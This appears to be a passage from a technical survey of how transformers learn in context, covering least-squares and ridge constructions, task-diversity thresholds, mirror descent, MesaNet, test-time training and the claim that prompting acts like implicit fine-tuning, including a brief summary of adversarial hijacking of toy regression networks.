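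In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) turned this into a construction with two layers, two heads per layer and four numbers per token. It uses linear attention, with a mask that keeps the query out of the sums. The first layer subtracts the averages. In the second layer, one head writes $V$ and $-V$ into two entries of the token, and the other writes much smaller multiples of $C(u-\bar x)$ into the remaining two. The standard deviation of the four entries then depends almost entirely on $V$, so normalizing the token divides the small entries by $V$, up to a known constant.

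Hagiwara then trained this architecture ten times on contexts of 50 noisy examples. If a trained network uses the construction, the factor by which its second layer normalization scales the query's token should correlate with $1/V$ across contexts. The correlation was above 0.9 in two runs and between 0.22 and 0.82 in the others. Average squared errors from the least-squares prediction ranged from 0.000058 to 0.0032. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.97, but another with a correlation of only 0.35 had an error of 0.000095. An earlier version without the mask, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, had larger errors. Two of its ten runs also had correlations above 0.9, but its most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51.

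Some of these networks probably divide by $V$ in the layer normalization, and others reach similar accuracy some other way. The evidence against gradient descent is indirect. Four gradient steps with the best step size give an error of 0.000061, about the same as the best network's, but Hagiwara argues that a two-layer network of this size is too small to take four steps.

The setting also favours a closed formula. The networks were trained to match least-squares predictions instead of noisy labels, and a penalty on the output weights encouraged a compact solution. With a single slope, the formula needs only one division, whereas regression on 20-dimensional inputs requires inverting a matrix. The experiments are still relevant to standard transformers, which also contain layer normalization, because they suggest that the random seed can determine which mechanism a network learns.

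### Away from the training distribution

A network that ran a textbook method would still run it on unfamiliar contexts. The 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues did not match least squares when its inputs were three times as large as in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a similar study, in which regression transformers failed after a shift in the prompts and their behaviour correlated with the spectrum of the training data. The paper takes these results as a sign that the transformers had memorized instead of learning an algorithm.

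That conclusion goes too far, because the single linear attention layer also fails on larger inputs even though it takes a gradient step. Its preconditioner also depends on the spectrum of the training inputs, so the same correlation could arise without memorized rules.

Scaling the labels is a more revealing test, because it would not change the relative error of least squares, gradient descent from zero or ridge regression with a fixed penalty. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* tested label scaling on ten-dimensional nonlinear regression and also widened the range of the inputs. The transformers predicted well on familiar tasks but failed under these shifts, even where classical estimators generalize exactly. The tasks were nonlinear, so the result applies only indirectly to networks trained on linear rules.

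In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied hijacking attacks, in which an adversary alters one or more examples in the context to make the network output a chosen number. They proved that replacing a single example can make the one-layer linear network produce any output. In the running example with step size 1/3, the layer predicts 5, but changing the second label from 4 to 19 makes it predict 20. Least squares predicts 24 on the same altered context, so an attack designed for one method can miss its target when applied to another. Researchers can therefore use such attacks to test whether two systems compute the same thing.

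Anwar and colleagues also found successful attacks on GPT-2-style networks trained with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. Attacks on the linear layer did not transfer to these networks, and attacks transferred poorly between the networks and least squares. Attacks transferred readily between small transformers trained from different random seeds but poorly between larger ones, although the larger ones were about equally accurate on ordinary contexts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the same training procedure may produce different algorithms.

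This may be right, but an attack search looks for the contexts where a network's peculiarities matter most, and two networks could follow nearly the same procedure on ordinary data and still disagree in those contexts. The comparison's textbook methods were a single gradient step and exact least squares, so the results are weaker evidence about Newton's method stopped before it converges.

Anwar and colleagues also made the GPT-2-style networks much more robust by training them on altered contexts. Training against a given number of altered examples even protected against larger numbers of them. Plain least squares lacks this robustness, because changing one label can move its prediction anywhere. A network that resists such changes therefore cannot be minimizing the squared error with all examples weighted equally.

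### How far the least-squares description holds

For deep softmax transformers on contexts like those in training, least squares is a well-supported description of the objective, with a ridge penalty if the labels are noisy. This account predicts that the networks will choose the minimum-norm solution in short contexts and that the penalty will vary with the noise level, and the trained networks matched both predictions. But the evidence comes from outputs and probes. None of these studies derives a loss from the weights of a deep softmax network, as von Oswald and colleagues could for one linear layer. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, least squares is so far only the behavioural objective of these networks. A different objective that agrees with it on typical training contexts would fit the same evidence, and the networks' failures on shifted and altered contexts are consistent with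 one.

We know less about the algorithm than about the objective. The pace of improvement and the ill-conditioned data show that the 12-layer network does not take one plain gradient step per layer and very likely corrects for curvature. Nobody has identified the update that its layers perform, and the differences between seeds suggest that networks trained on this task may not all use the same one.

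## How the training tasks set the inner objective

Most of the regression networks described so far were trained with a new rule in every sequence, and they learned to behave like least squares or ridge regression. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead trained transformers on a fixed set of $M$ rules. Ridge regression is not the best predictor for such a set, so the experiment can distinguish a transformer that has learned a predictor suited to its training tasks from one that has learned a predictor suited to regression in general.

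The $M$ rules were drawn once from a standard Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence used one of them with new inputs and new label noise. Each rule had 8 coordinates, each context held up to 16 examples, and the noise had variance 0.25. The main network was an 8-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family, trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step.

### One formula with two priors

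Training rewards a low squared error on the next label. For a given context, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible labels, weighted by how probable each one is. The noise averages to zero, so this is also the prediction of the average rule, with every rule $w$ weighted by its probability given the context. If the noise is Gaussian, Bayes' theorem gives that probability as

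$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; p(w)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2\Big),$$

where the prior $p(w)$ is how often each rule occurs in training. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2 \;-\; \log p(w).$$

The squared error on the context comes from the Gaussian noise, and $-\log p(w)$ penalizes rules that are rare in training. For rules drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the penalty is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2$, which gives the ridge solution with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. The weighted average of all rules is the same vector, because a Gaussian distribution's average is also its peak.

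A different noise distribution would give a different inner loss. Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise, leads to a sum of absolute errors. Suppose three examples all have input 1 and their labels are 1, 1 and 4. The best fit is 2 under squared error but 1 under absolute error. Separately, the squared error in the base objective makes the average over rules the best output whatever the noise is. Raventós and colleagues varied the tasks but always used Gaussian noise, so for regression the link between the noise and the inner loss is supported by this derivation and not by an experiment.

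With a fixed set of $M$ equally common rules $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, the best predictor is the known-task average,

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^M p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert Xw^{(i)} - y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\lVert Xw^{(j)} - y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)} .$$

The predictor that Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error) has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, while ridge regression has the lowest loss on new rules from the Gaussian distribution.

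For example, suppose the known rules are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the true rule is $w = 0.5$, and the context is the single pair (1, 0.5). The rule $w = 1$ misses the label by 0.5, and $w = -1$ misses by 1.5. With noise variance 0.25, their weights are proportional to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$, or about 98% and 2%. For the query 1, the known-task average predicts $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, whereas ridge regression predicts $0.5/(1+0.25) = 0.4$.

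More data from the true rule makes the known-task average less accurate. Nearly all the weight goes to the closer rule, so the average's prediction approaches 1, while the ridge prediction approaches the correct 0.5. The difference between their errors grows from 0.36 to 0.5, even though the predictions move slightly closer together, from 0.56 apart to 0.5.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

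With up to about 64 training rules, the network's error closely followed that of the known-task average. It was close to optimal on the training rules but poor on new ones. With more rules, the network moved from the known-task average toward ridge regression. It then did much better than the known-task average on new rules, but no longer reached the lowest possible loss on the training rules.

Raventós and colleagues next gave the network more sequences per rule by doubling and quadrupling the batch size. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data moved the network closer to the known-task average. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the training loss rewards the known-task average. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

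The threshold marks where the effect of additional training changes direction, so a network trained on fewer rules than the threshold can still do well on new ones. This may be why Garg and colleagues' network did well after training on only 10,000 rules.

At the threshold, the known-task average still does clearly worse than ridge regression on new rules, so the threshold is not simply the point where the two predictors become the same. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network stores the known rules imprecisely, which would blur the prior. They replaced each known rule in the average with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new rules. From $2^{13}$ rules onward, the network still did better than this blurred average.

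The network might also need more training. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training a smaller 4-layer network on up to eight times as much data as the basic run. Its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ rules. For most numbers of rules $M$ below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and the time at which it began to move away grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$. With more than $2^{10}$ rules, it did not move away within 2 million steps, although the same trend predicted that it would. The experiment does not rule out that it would do so much later.

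Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of a network trained on a fixed set of rules with those of a network trained on unlimited rules. When the fixed set had about $2^{13}$ rules or more, the averaged network had hardly any extra training loss, but with fewer rules the loss rose sharply. This suggests that networks trained on many fixed rules find much the same solution as networks that never see a rule twice.

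The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, from about $2^{14}$ rules for 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, whereas the number of rules needed to cover the space evenly grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large network weights during training, lowered the threshold, and making the small network wider or deeper raised it. Two networks trained on the same tasks can therefore end up with different inner objectives.

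Raventós and colleagues also drew the rules' coordinates from a Laplace distribution. The most probable rule then minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, as in the lasso. They again found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ rules. They compared these networks with one trained on unlimited Laplace rules rather than with an exact formula, so the result doesn't establish which penalty the networks use.

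### When training returns to the known tasks

A network can settle on ridge regression even when the known-task average has a lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The known-task average must store every training rule, whereas ridge regression needs only a short formula and a penalty. They assume that networks start out biased toward simple predictors and that evidence from training gradually outweighs this bias.

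In their model, the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the known-task average is

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; C .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss of the known-task average is. $C$ is its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate from the smallest file into which they can compress the code and data of each predictor, raised to a power $\beta$. The exponent $1-\alpha$ is below 1, so each further step adds less evidence than the one before. The odds are even after

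$$N^\star = \left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

steps. If $\alpha$ were 1/2, doubling the complexity cost would quadruple this time. More rules also shrink $\Delta L$, because the two predictors become more alike, and this delays the change further.

The model predicts three regimes. With few rules, the known-task average takes little memory to store, and the network behaves like it almost from the start. With an intermediate number, the network behaves like ridge regression first and like the known-task average later. With many rules, this switch comes too late for any practical training run to reach. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression, classification and a task where the network predicts draws of coloured balls from an urn. In the urn task, they also confirmed that $N^\star$ grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

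Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each group of 11 training runs. The fitted model predicted the outputs of the regression transformers with an average $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. This is a strong result for so few parameters, but they supplied the two predictors in advance and tested the model only on sequences from the training tasks. The model describes which predictor the outputs resemble but doesn't explain how the network computes them. The measure of complexity is also rough, since in three classification conditions they had to multiply the estimated size of the simpler predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

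In the urn task, wider feedforward layers made networks favour the known tasks more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that thresholds rose when they enlarged their small network.

The two groups disagree about what happens beyond the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that networks there keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this, because their networks approached both predictors and approached the known-task average faster. These observations are compatible, because a network that is still becoming more accurate loses errors that separate it from both predictors, so both distances can fall at once. Predicting whether it would eventually turn away from ridge regression requires extrapolation. Wurgaft and colleagues' examples use 256 and 512 rules and 100,000 training steps. Some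 of their urn networks also stopped moving toward the known-task average before reaching it, which their model does not predict.

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian, because the prior that suits ridge regression is not the distribution of the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call the same behaviour approximately Bayesian once they account for the preference for simple predictors. Under either view, the penalty in the inner objective can reflect the broad distribution that produced the training rules, even though training used only a finite sample from it. The objective can also change during training, so a description that fits one checkpoint may not fit a later one.

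### Squared error on learned features

The noise and the prior do not settle which inputs the loss applies to. The team that compared a single linear attention layer with a gradient step also trained a network on sine waves, $y = a\sin(x+\rho)$. The amplitude $a$ and the phase $\rho$ were new in every context of 10 points. No linear function of $x$ fits such a curve, but

$$a\sin(x+\rho) = (a\cos\rho)\,\sin x + (a\sin\rho)\,\cos x .$$

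The problem is linear in the two features $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, which all the curves share. As with the nonlinear dynamical systems, a feedforward network can learn useful features $m(x)$ during training, and an attention layer can fit their coefficients by taking a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(w^\top m(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 .$$

The team first hand-constructed weights that do this. They then trained a network with one feedforward block and one linear attention layer, and compared it with a control that had the constructed gradient step built in and learned only the rest. The parts the two networks shared started from the same weights. After training, the networks produced nearly the same curves both before and after the attention layer's update, and their sensitivities to the query also agreed well.

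A transformer can be constructed to take a gradient step on learned features, and this construction matches a trained network, but there is no proof that training leads to it. The evidence is weaker than for linear regression because the comparison covers only the fitted curves, not the features. The feedforward block also receives the labels of the context examples, so the features may depend on them.

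### Losses for class labels

For two classes, labelled 1 and −1, logistic regression gives the label $y$ the probability $1/(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x))$. The earlier derivation works in the same way, but the negative logarithm of this probability takes the place of the squared error. With a Gaussian prior, the result has the form of the regularized logistic loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\big(1+\exp(-y_i\,w^\top x_i)\big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

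In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) built transformers by hand that minimize the logistic loss with Newton's method, using linear attention and feedforward layers. As the target error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the depth of the construction grows only as $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but its width grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore requires a network 100 million times as wide, so training is unlikely to find this construction. Giannou and colleagues also trained transformers on the task. Those with few layers reached a lower loss than the corresponding number of Newton steps, which suggests that they used another method.

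Softmax attention suits a closely related loss. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* uses the exponential loss $L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i \exp(-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i)$, which researchers often group with logistic regression. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by the loss itself and moves in the direction

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-y_j\,\theta^\top x_j)} .$$

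The weights $\alpha_i$ are exactly softmax weights. The softmax normalization, which adds an unwanted offset in linear regression, is therefore part of the algorithm here, and each attention layer can perform one step exactly.

Suppose two examples have $y_i x_i$ equal to 1 and 2. At $\theta = 0$ they count equally, but at $\theta = 1$ their weights are 73% and 27%. Later steps depend increasingly on the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, the exponential loss has no minimum, because lengthening a $\theta$ that separates them always lowers the loss. With more layers, $\theta$ keeps growing while its direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin.

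This algorithm can be constructed directly, and training provably produces it, though the proof covers only the teacher-based training described in the previous section. The teacher takes a plain gradient step, but the trained layer takes a normalized one because that is the form its softmax can express. The inner loss comes from the teacher's targets rather than from label noise, which is absent both here and in the setting of Giannou and colleagues. Both works show that transformers can reduce losses other than squared error, but neither shows that the training data would lead them to do so.

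Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained attention layers directly on labels. They placed several random class vectors on a sphere and gave every input the class of the nearest one. The layers learned to predict a query's class from labelled examples. The base objective was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class.

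Dragutinović and colleagues first constructed a linear attention layer that takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy of the context, starting from zero weights. If the vector $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the resulting class scores for the query are

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\langle x_i, x_\star\rangle ,$$

and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. This is the formula for a gradient step on squared error. With zero weights, each of the $C$ classes has probability $1/C$, so the cross-entropy gradient contains $1/C - y_i$ where the squared-error gradient contains $-y_i$. The extra term changes the scores of all classes by the same amount, and the final softmax ignores such a change. The weights of a one-step classifier therefore cannot reveal which of the two losses it reduces. The losses would generally lead to different results from the second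 step on.

With softmax attention, the examples count according to $\exp(\langle x_i, x_\star\rangle/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is now a width that the layer learns. For inputs of length 1, this equals a constant times the radial basis function kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_\star) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_\star\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

A kernel is an inner product between features of two inputs, and this kernel has infinitely many features. The layer can therefore take a gradient step on a linear classifier in that feature space without a feedforward network to compute the features. Softmax normalization also shortens the step when many examples lie near the query.

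Dragutinović and colleagues compared the trained layers with these gradient steps on 512 contexts, using the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy of the prediction. They also compared the layers' predictions and sensitivities during training. They report that both the linear and the softmax layers use the constructed solutions, though this is an empirical finding and not a proof. Softmax attention did better on difficult versions of the task, and it needed both the kernel and the adaptive step to do so.

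Calling this computation gradient descent is partly a choice of description. One kernel gradient step from zero is also a weighted vote among the examples' classes, in which closer examples count more, and that description doesn't mention a loss. In *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Li, Duan and Liang (2025) studied a case where the vote becomes a lookup. They proved that a single softmax layer, trained on a broad class of nonlinear functions, learns to put nearly all its attention on examples whose input matches the query. It then returns their label.

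The training tasks explain this result too. The layer has no shared structure to fit because the functions have little in common except a limit on how fast they change. The contexts are long enough to contain matching inputs, so copying the label of a matching example gives the right answer. A kernel of very small width would do the same, so there is no sharp line between a kernel gradient step and a lookup.

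### Mirror descent on mixture weights

For sequences of discrete tokens, the unknown can be a set of probabilities instead of a linear rule. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, generated sequences in which each token depends on one of the $m$ tokens before it. The generator picks the token $g$ places back with probability $\lambda_g$, then draws the next token from a table $\pi$ of transition probabilities. The table is the same for all sequences, so a network can store it in its weights, but the mixture weights $\lambda$ change with each sequence, so the network has to infer them from the context.

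The natural inner objective is the log-likelihood of the sequence, which a good $\lambda$ makes large:

$$\ell(\lambda) = \sum_k \log \sum_{g=1}^m \lambda_g\,\pi(y_{k-g}, y_k).$$

An ordinary gradient step could make some of the mixture weights negative. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying instead of adding:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_g \exp(\eta\,\partial \ell/\partial\lambda_g)}{\sum_h \lambda_h \exp(\eta\,\partial \ell/\partial\lambda_h)} .$$

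The known-task average in regression has the same form. Starting from equal weights on the $M$ rules, a single such step to reduce their weighted squared error gives exactly the weights $p_i$ of the earlier formula if the step size is $1/2\sigma^2$, so the noise level determines the step size.

D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that takes one mirror descent step from equal mixture weights. For every token, the first layer computes how likely each earlier position is to have produced it. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence. The third applies a softmax to the averages to get the new mixture weights, then uses these weights to combine the most recent tokens. The output matrix then applies the table $\pi$.

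Suppose a sequence uses two letters, A and B. Each token depends on one of the previous two tokens, and the generator repeats that token's letter 90% of the time. If B, A is followed by A, the source is the most recent position with probability 0.9 and the one before it with probability 0.1. If A, A is followed by A, both probabilities are 0.5. If these probabilities average 0.7 and 0.3 over the sequence and the layer multiplies the averages by 5 before the softmax, the mixture weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

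The distribution of training tasks affects the inner objective through the step size. D'Angelo and Flammarion drew $\lambda$ uniformly from all possible mixtures and proved that, when the context contains little evidence, a step of size $1/(m+1)$ agrees to first order with the best Bayesian estimate. Repeating the calculation for a Dirichlet distribution with concentration $c$, which favours nearly equal mixtures when $c$ is large, gives a step size of $1/(mc+1)$. With two positions ($m = 2$), the step size is 1/3 for uniform mixtures and 1/21 for $c = 10$. A narrower spread of tasks shortens the step, just as it increases the ridge penalty.

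Trained three-layer transformers, in both a simplified and a standard version, were about as accurate as one mirror descent step at all the sequence lengths tested, and their attention patterns resembled those of the construction. In the simplified networks, D'Angelo and Flammarion could also compare the first layer's attention matrix with the true table $\pi$, and the two agreed well. The outputs, attention and weights of trained networks are therefore evidence that training finds this algorithm, but nobody has proved that it does.

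On long sequences, one step of mirror descent predicts less accurately than the Bayesian estimate. Five-layer networks were about as accurate as two steps, although D'Angelo and Flammarion stress that they compared only performance. With ever more steps, mirror descent approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and predicts worse than the Bayesian estimate. Stopping early acts much like a penalty, as it does in regression. Here it keeps the mixture weights spread out, so the number of steps can supply part of the effective prior.

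## Whether language models learn from examples in the same way

The networks discussed so far worked on vectors and synthetic tasks. Some language models contain layers whose designers built a least-squares loss into the architecture, so the inner loss of those layers is known by design. Ordinary pretrained transformers have no such layer, so researchers would have to show from their outputs, activations or weights that they reduce a loss over the examples in a prompt.

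### A layer that solves a ridge problem at every token

Linear attention can approach a least-squares solution, but only over many layers. In their work on dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues designed a layer that gets there in one step and called it the mesa-layer. At position $t$, each head takes the keys $k$ and values $v$ of all tokens so far and finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

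$$\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

and outputs $\hat\Phi_t q_t$. The keys are the inputs of a regression problem, the values are its targets, and the query vector $q_t$ is the new input. Each head learns its own penalty $\lambda$ in training.

The solution has the same form as in the ridge problem for dynamical systems:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} v_{t'}k_{t'}^\top\Big)R_t,\qquad R_t=\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} k_{t'}k_{t'}^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

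Linear attention compresses its context into the matrix given by the sum in front of $R_t$. If the penalty $\lambda$ is very large, $R_t$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the layer behaves like linear attention up to a scale factor.

Each token adds only one term $k_tk_t^\top$ to the matrix being inverted, so the layer can avoid the slow process of inverting it from scratch every time. It can start from $R_0=I/\lambda$ and compute each $R_t$ from $R_{t-1}$ with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Akyürek and colleagues used the same formula in their construction for ridge regression, but they needed a separate group of layers for each example, whereas the mesa-layer has the update built in.

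Von Oswald and colleagues also saw the layer as a test of their hypothesis. If standard transformers use many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves the problem exactly should improve them. An improvement would be only weak evidence, though, because an exact solver could help whatever the other layers compute.

### MesaNet

The recursive update has two practical drawbacks. It processes tokens one after another, which wastes the parallel hardware used for training. It also becomes unstable when the layer gradually forgets old tokens, as good recurrent language models do, because forgetting shrinks the penalty exponentially along with the old data. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, report that with 400 million parameters the original layer was already an order of magnitude slower to train. Without forgetting, its perplexity was about 23% worse. (Perplexity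 measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

Their new version keeps two running sums,

$$G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top,$$

where $\gamma_t$ controls how much of the past remains and $\beta_t$ how strongly the new token counts. Both lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the token. The output is $G_tq_t^*$, where $q_t^*$ solves

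$$(H_t+\Lambda)\,q_t^*=q_t$$

and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties that forgetting does not affect. The vector $q_t^*$ plays the same role as the preconditioned input in the multi-layer algorithm for dynamical systems.

The layer finds $q_t^*$ with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver for linear systems. Most of the computation in each iteration is multiplying $H_t$ by a vector. This product has the form of linear attention, so existing parallel code can compute it for a whole chunk of tokens at once. With zero iterations, $q_t^*$ equals $q_t$ and the layer is linear attention with forgetting. The main experiments used 30 iterations.

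Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens of text. They compared each MesaNet with models that had the same number of parameters, the same data in the same order and the same architecture apart from the layer that mixes information between tokens. The 1-billion-parameter MesaNet had a lower average perplexity than the established recurrent models and about the same as the transformer. The table gives accuracies in percent for the 1-billion-parameter models. The reasoning tasks are those where a longer view of the text helps, and the last column shows accuracy at unscrambling words after 100 examples.

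| Model | Reasoning | Recall from the context | Unscrambling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

The other recurrent models in the table also have an inner loss, but they do less to reduce it. DeltaNet takes one gradient step per token on the squared error of the latest key and value alone, and Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting. Solving the full problem gives MesaNet a small advantage over them. The transformer, which has no built-in loss, is much better at recall, probably because it keeps every token while the recurrent models have to compress them. It is also better at translation from examples.

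MesaNet and the transformer had equal average perplexity, but MesaNet predicted better early in a text, until somewhere past the 512th token, and worse later. A transformer that could attend only to the last 1,024 tokens had better average perplexity than most of the recurrent models, so the average is a poor measure of how well a model uses a long context.

### The loss of one layer and the objective of a model

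Designers chose the form of the loss in a mesa-layer, but training sets the keys, the values, the penalties and the rate of forgetting. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore write that training discovers the objectives in a MesaNet, but not the optimizers.

They also found that these objectives differ widely between heads. In almost every layer, the problem became harder to solve as the text grew longer for one or two heads but stayed easy for the others. When each solver stopped once its error was small enough, the model did as well with about 9 iterations on average as it did with 30.

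A MesaNet therefore solves many separate regression problems, and its feedforward layers process the results in between. The targets are internal vectors that need not represent the next word, so a head could fit its targets perfectly and still contribute to a wrong prediction. Even if we know the loss of every such layer, we can't infer from that alone what the model as a whole pursues, if it pursues anything.

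Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied a related family of models. Each layer in these models contains a small network that is updated by gradient descent to map keys to values as the layer processes its input. Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of the update, so that each step made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. Performance hardly changed. A language model's perplexity went from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.6%.

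The simplest such layer shows how this is possible. Its inner model is a matrix $\Phi$ that starts at zero, and its loss is $-v^\top\Phi k$, which is lower when $\Phi k$ and $v$ agree more. A descent step gives $\eta vk^\top$, and an ascent step gives $-\eta vk^\top$. If training also reverses the sign of the matrix that produces the values, the two layers have identical outputs. Liu and colleagues show that more complicated inner networks can also be rewritten as a form of linear attention with learned values, so the rest of the model can adapt to the reversed sign.

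They also ran more inner steps at test time than the models had used in training. This lowered the inner loss but made the models perform worse. The result is weaker evidence than the ascent experiment because the surrounding weights had adapted to a fixed number of steps. The ascent experiment avoids this problem by retraining the models.

They did not test the mesa-layer, and the reversal would not apply to it directly, because a ridge loss has a minimum but no maximum. But the experiment shows that the loss used to define a layer can be a poor guide to what the layer contributes. The regression networks are easier to interpret because their targets are the labels in the input and their output has to predict another label. A hidden layer of a language model has no such outside reference for its targets.

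### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

The best-known claim about ordinary language models is that a prompt with examples has much the same effect as fine-tuning, which means training the model further on those examples (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*).

Their argument begins with a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training input $x_i$ adds a term $e_ix_i^\top$ to the starting weights $W_0$, where the error signal $e_i$ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer returns

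$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_ix_i^\top\Big)x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,\langle x_i,x\rangle .$$

The last sum is linear attention with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Dai and colleagues then read this equation in the other direction. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the tokens of the examples, $x_i'$, from the rest of the prompt. For a query vector $q$, the head returns

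$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_i (W_Vx_i')(W_Kx_i')^\top\Big)q ,$$

where $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the head would apply without examples (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). The examples therefore act like a change to that matrix. Dai and colleagues call the values $W_Vx_i'$ meta-gradients, by analogy with the error signals.

The analogy leaves out the loss, because the error signals in the first equation are gradients of something that training reduces, while the values in the second are whatever the value matrix produces. In the one-layer regression network, the values are the errors of a linear model on the examples, which researchers confirmed by comparing the trained weights with the construction. The algebra of Dai and colleagues cannot replace that comparison because it works for any weights, even random ones.

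Dropping the softmax also matters. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) studied the attention form of a gradient-trained layer with a softmax added. Adding an example then changes the output abruptly, however small its error signal, because its key enters the softmax denominator. For example, if a head attends to a single value of 4 and a second token arrives with an equal score and a value of 0, linear attention leaves the output unchanged, but softmax attention halves it to 2. Schlegel and colleagues had to attach a separate weight to each stored example to derive a proper gradient rule.

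The claim therefore depends mainly on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning, they updated only the key and value matrices, in a single pass through the examples in the same order as in the prompt.

They report three similarities:

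- Of the test questions that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- Prompting and fine-tuning changed the outputs of the attention layers in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23. Random changes scored about 0.
- The attention weights under prompting were closer to those after fine-tuning (0.44 and 0.43) than to those before it (0.34 and 0.36).

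The first result partly reflects how accurate prompting was. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model classified 92.7% correctly with a prompt and 73.9% after fine-tuning. Prompting corrected 91.8% of the reviews that fine-tuning had corrected, but a method that is right 92.7% of the time would probably get most of those right anyway. The two procedures also differ in accuracy by a large margin.

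### Similarity in untrained networks

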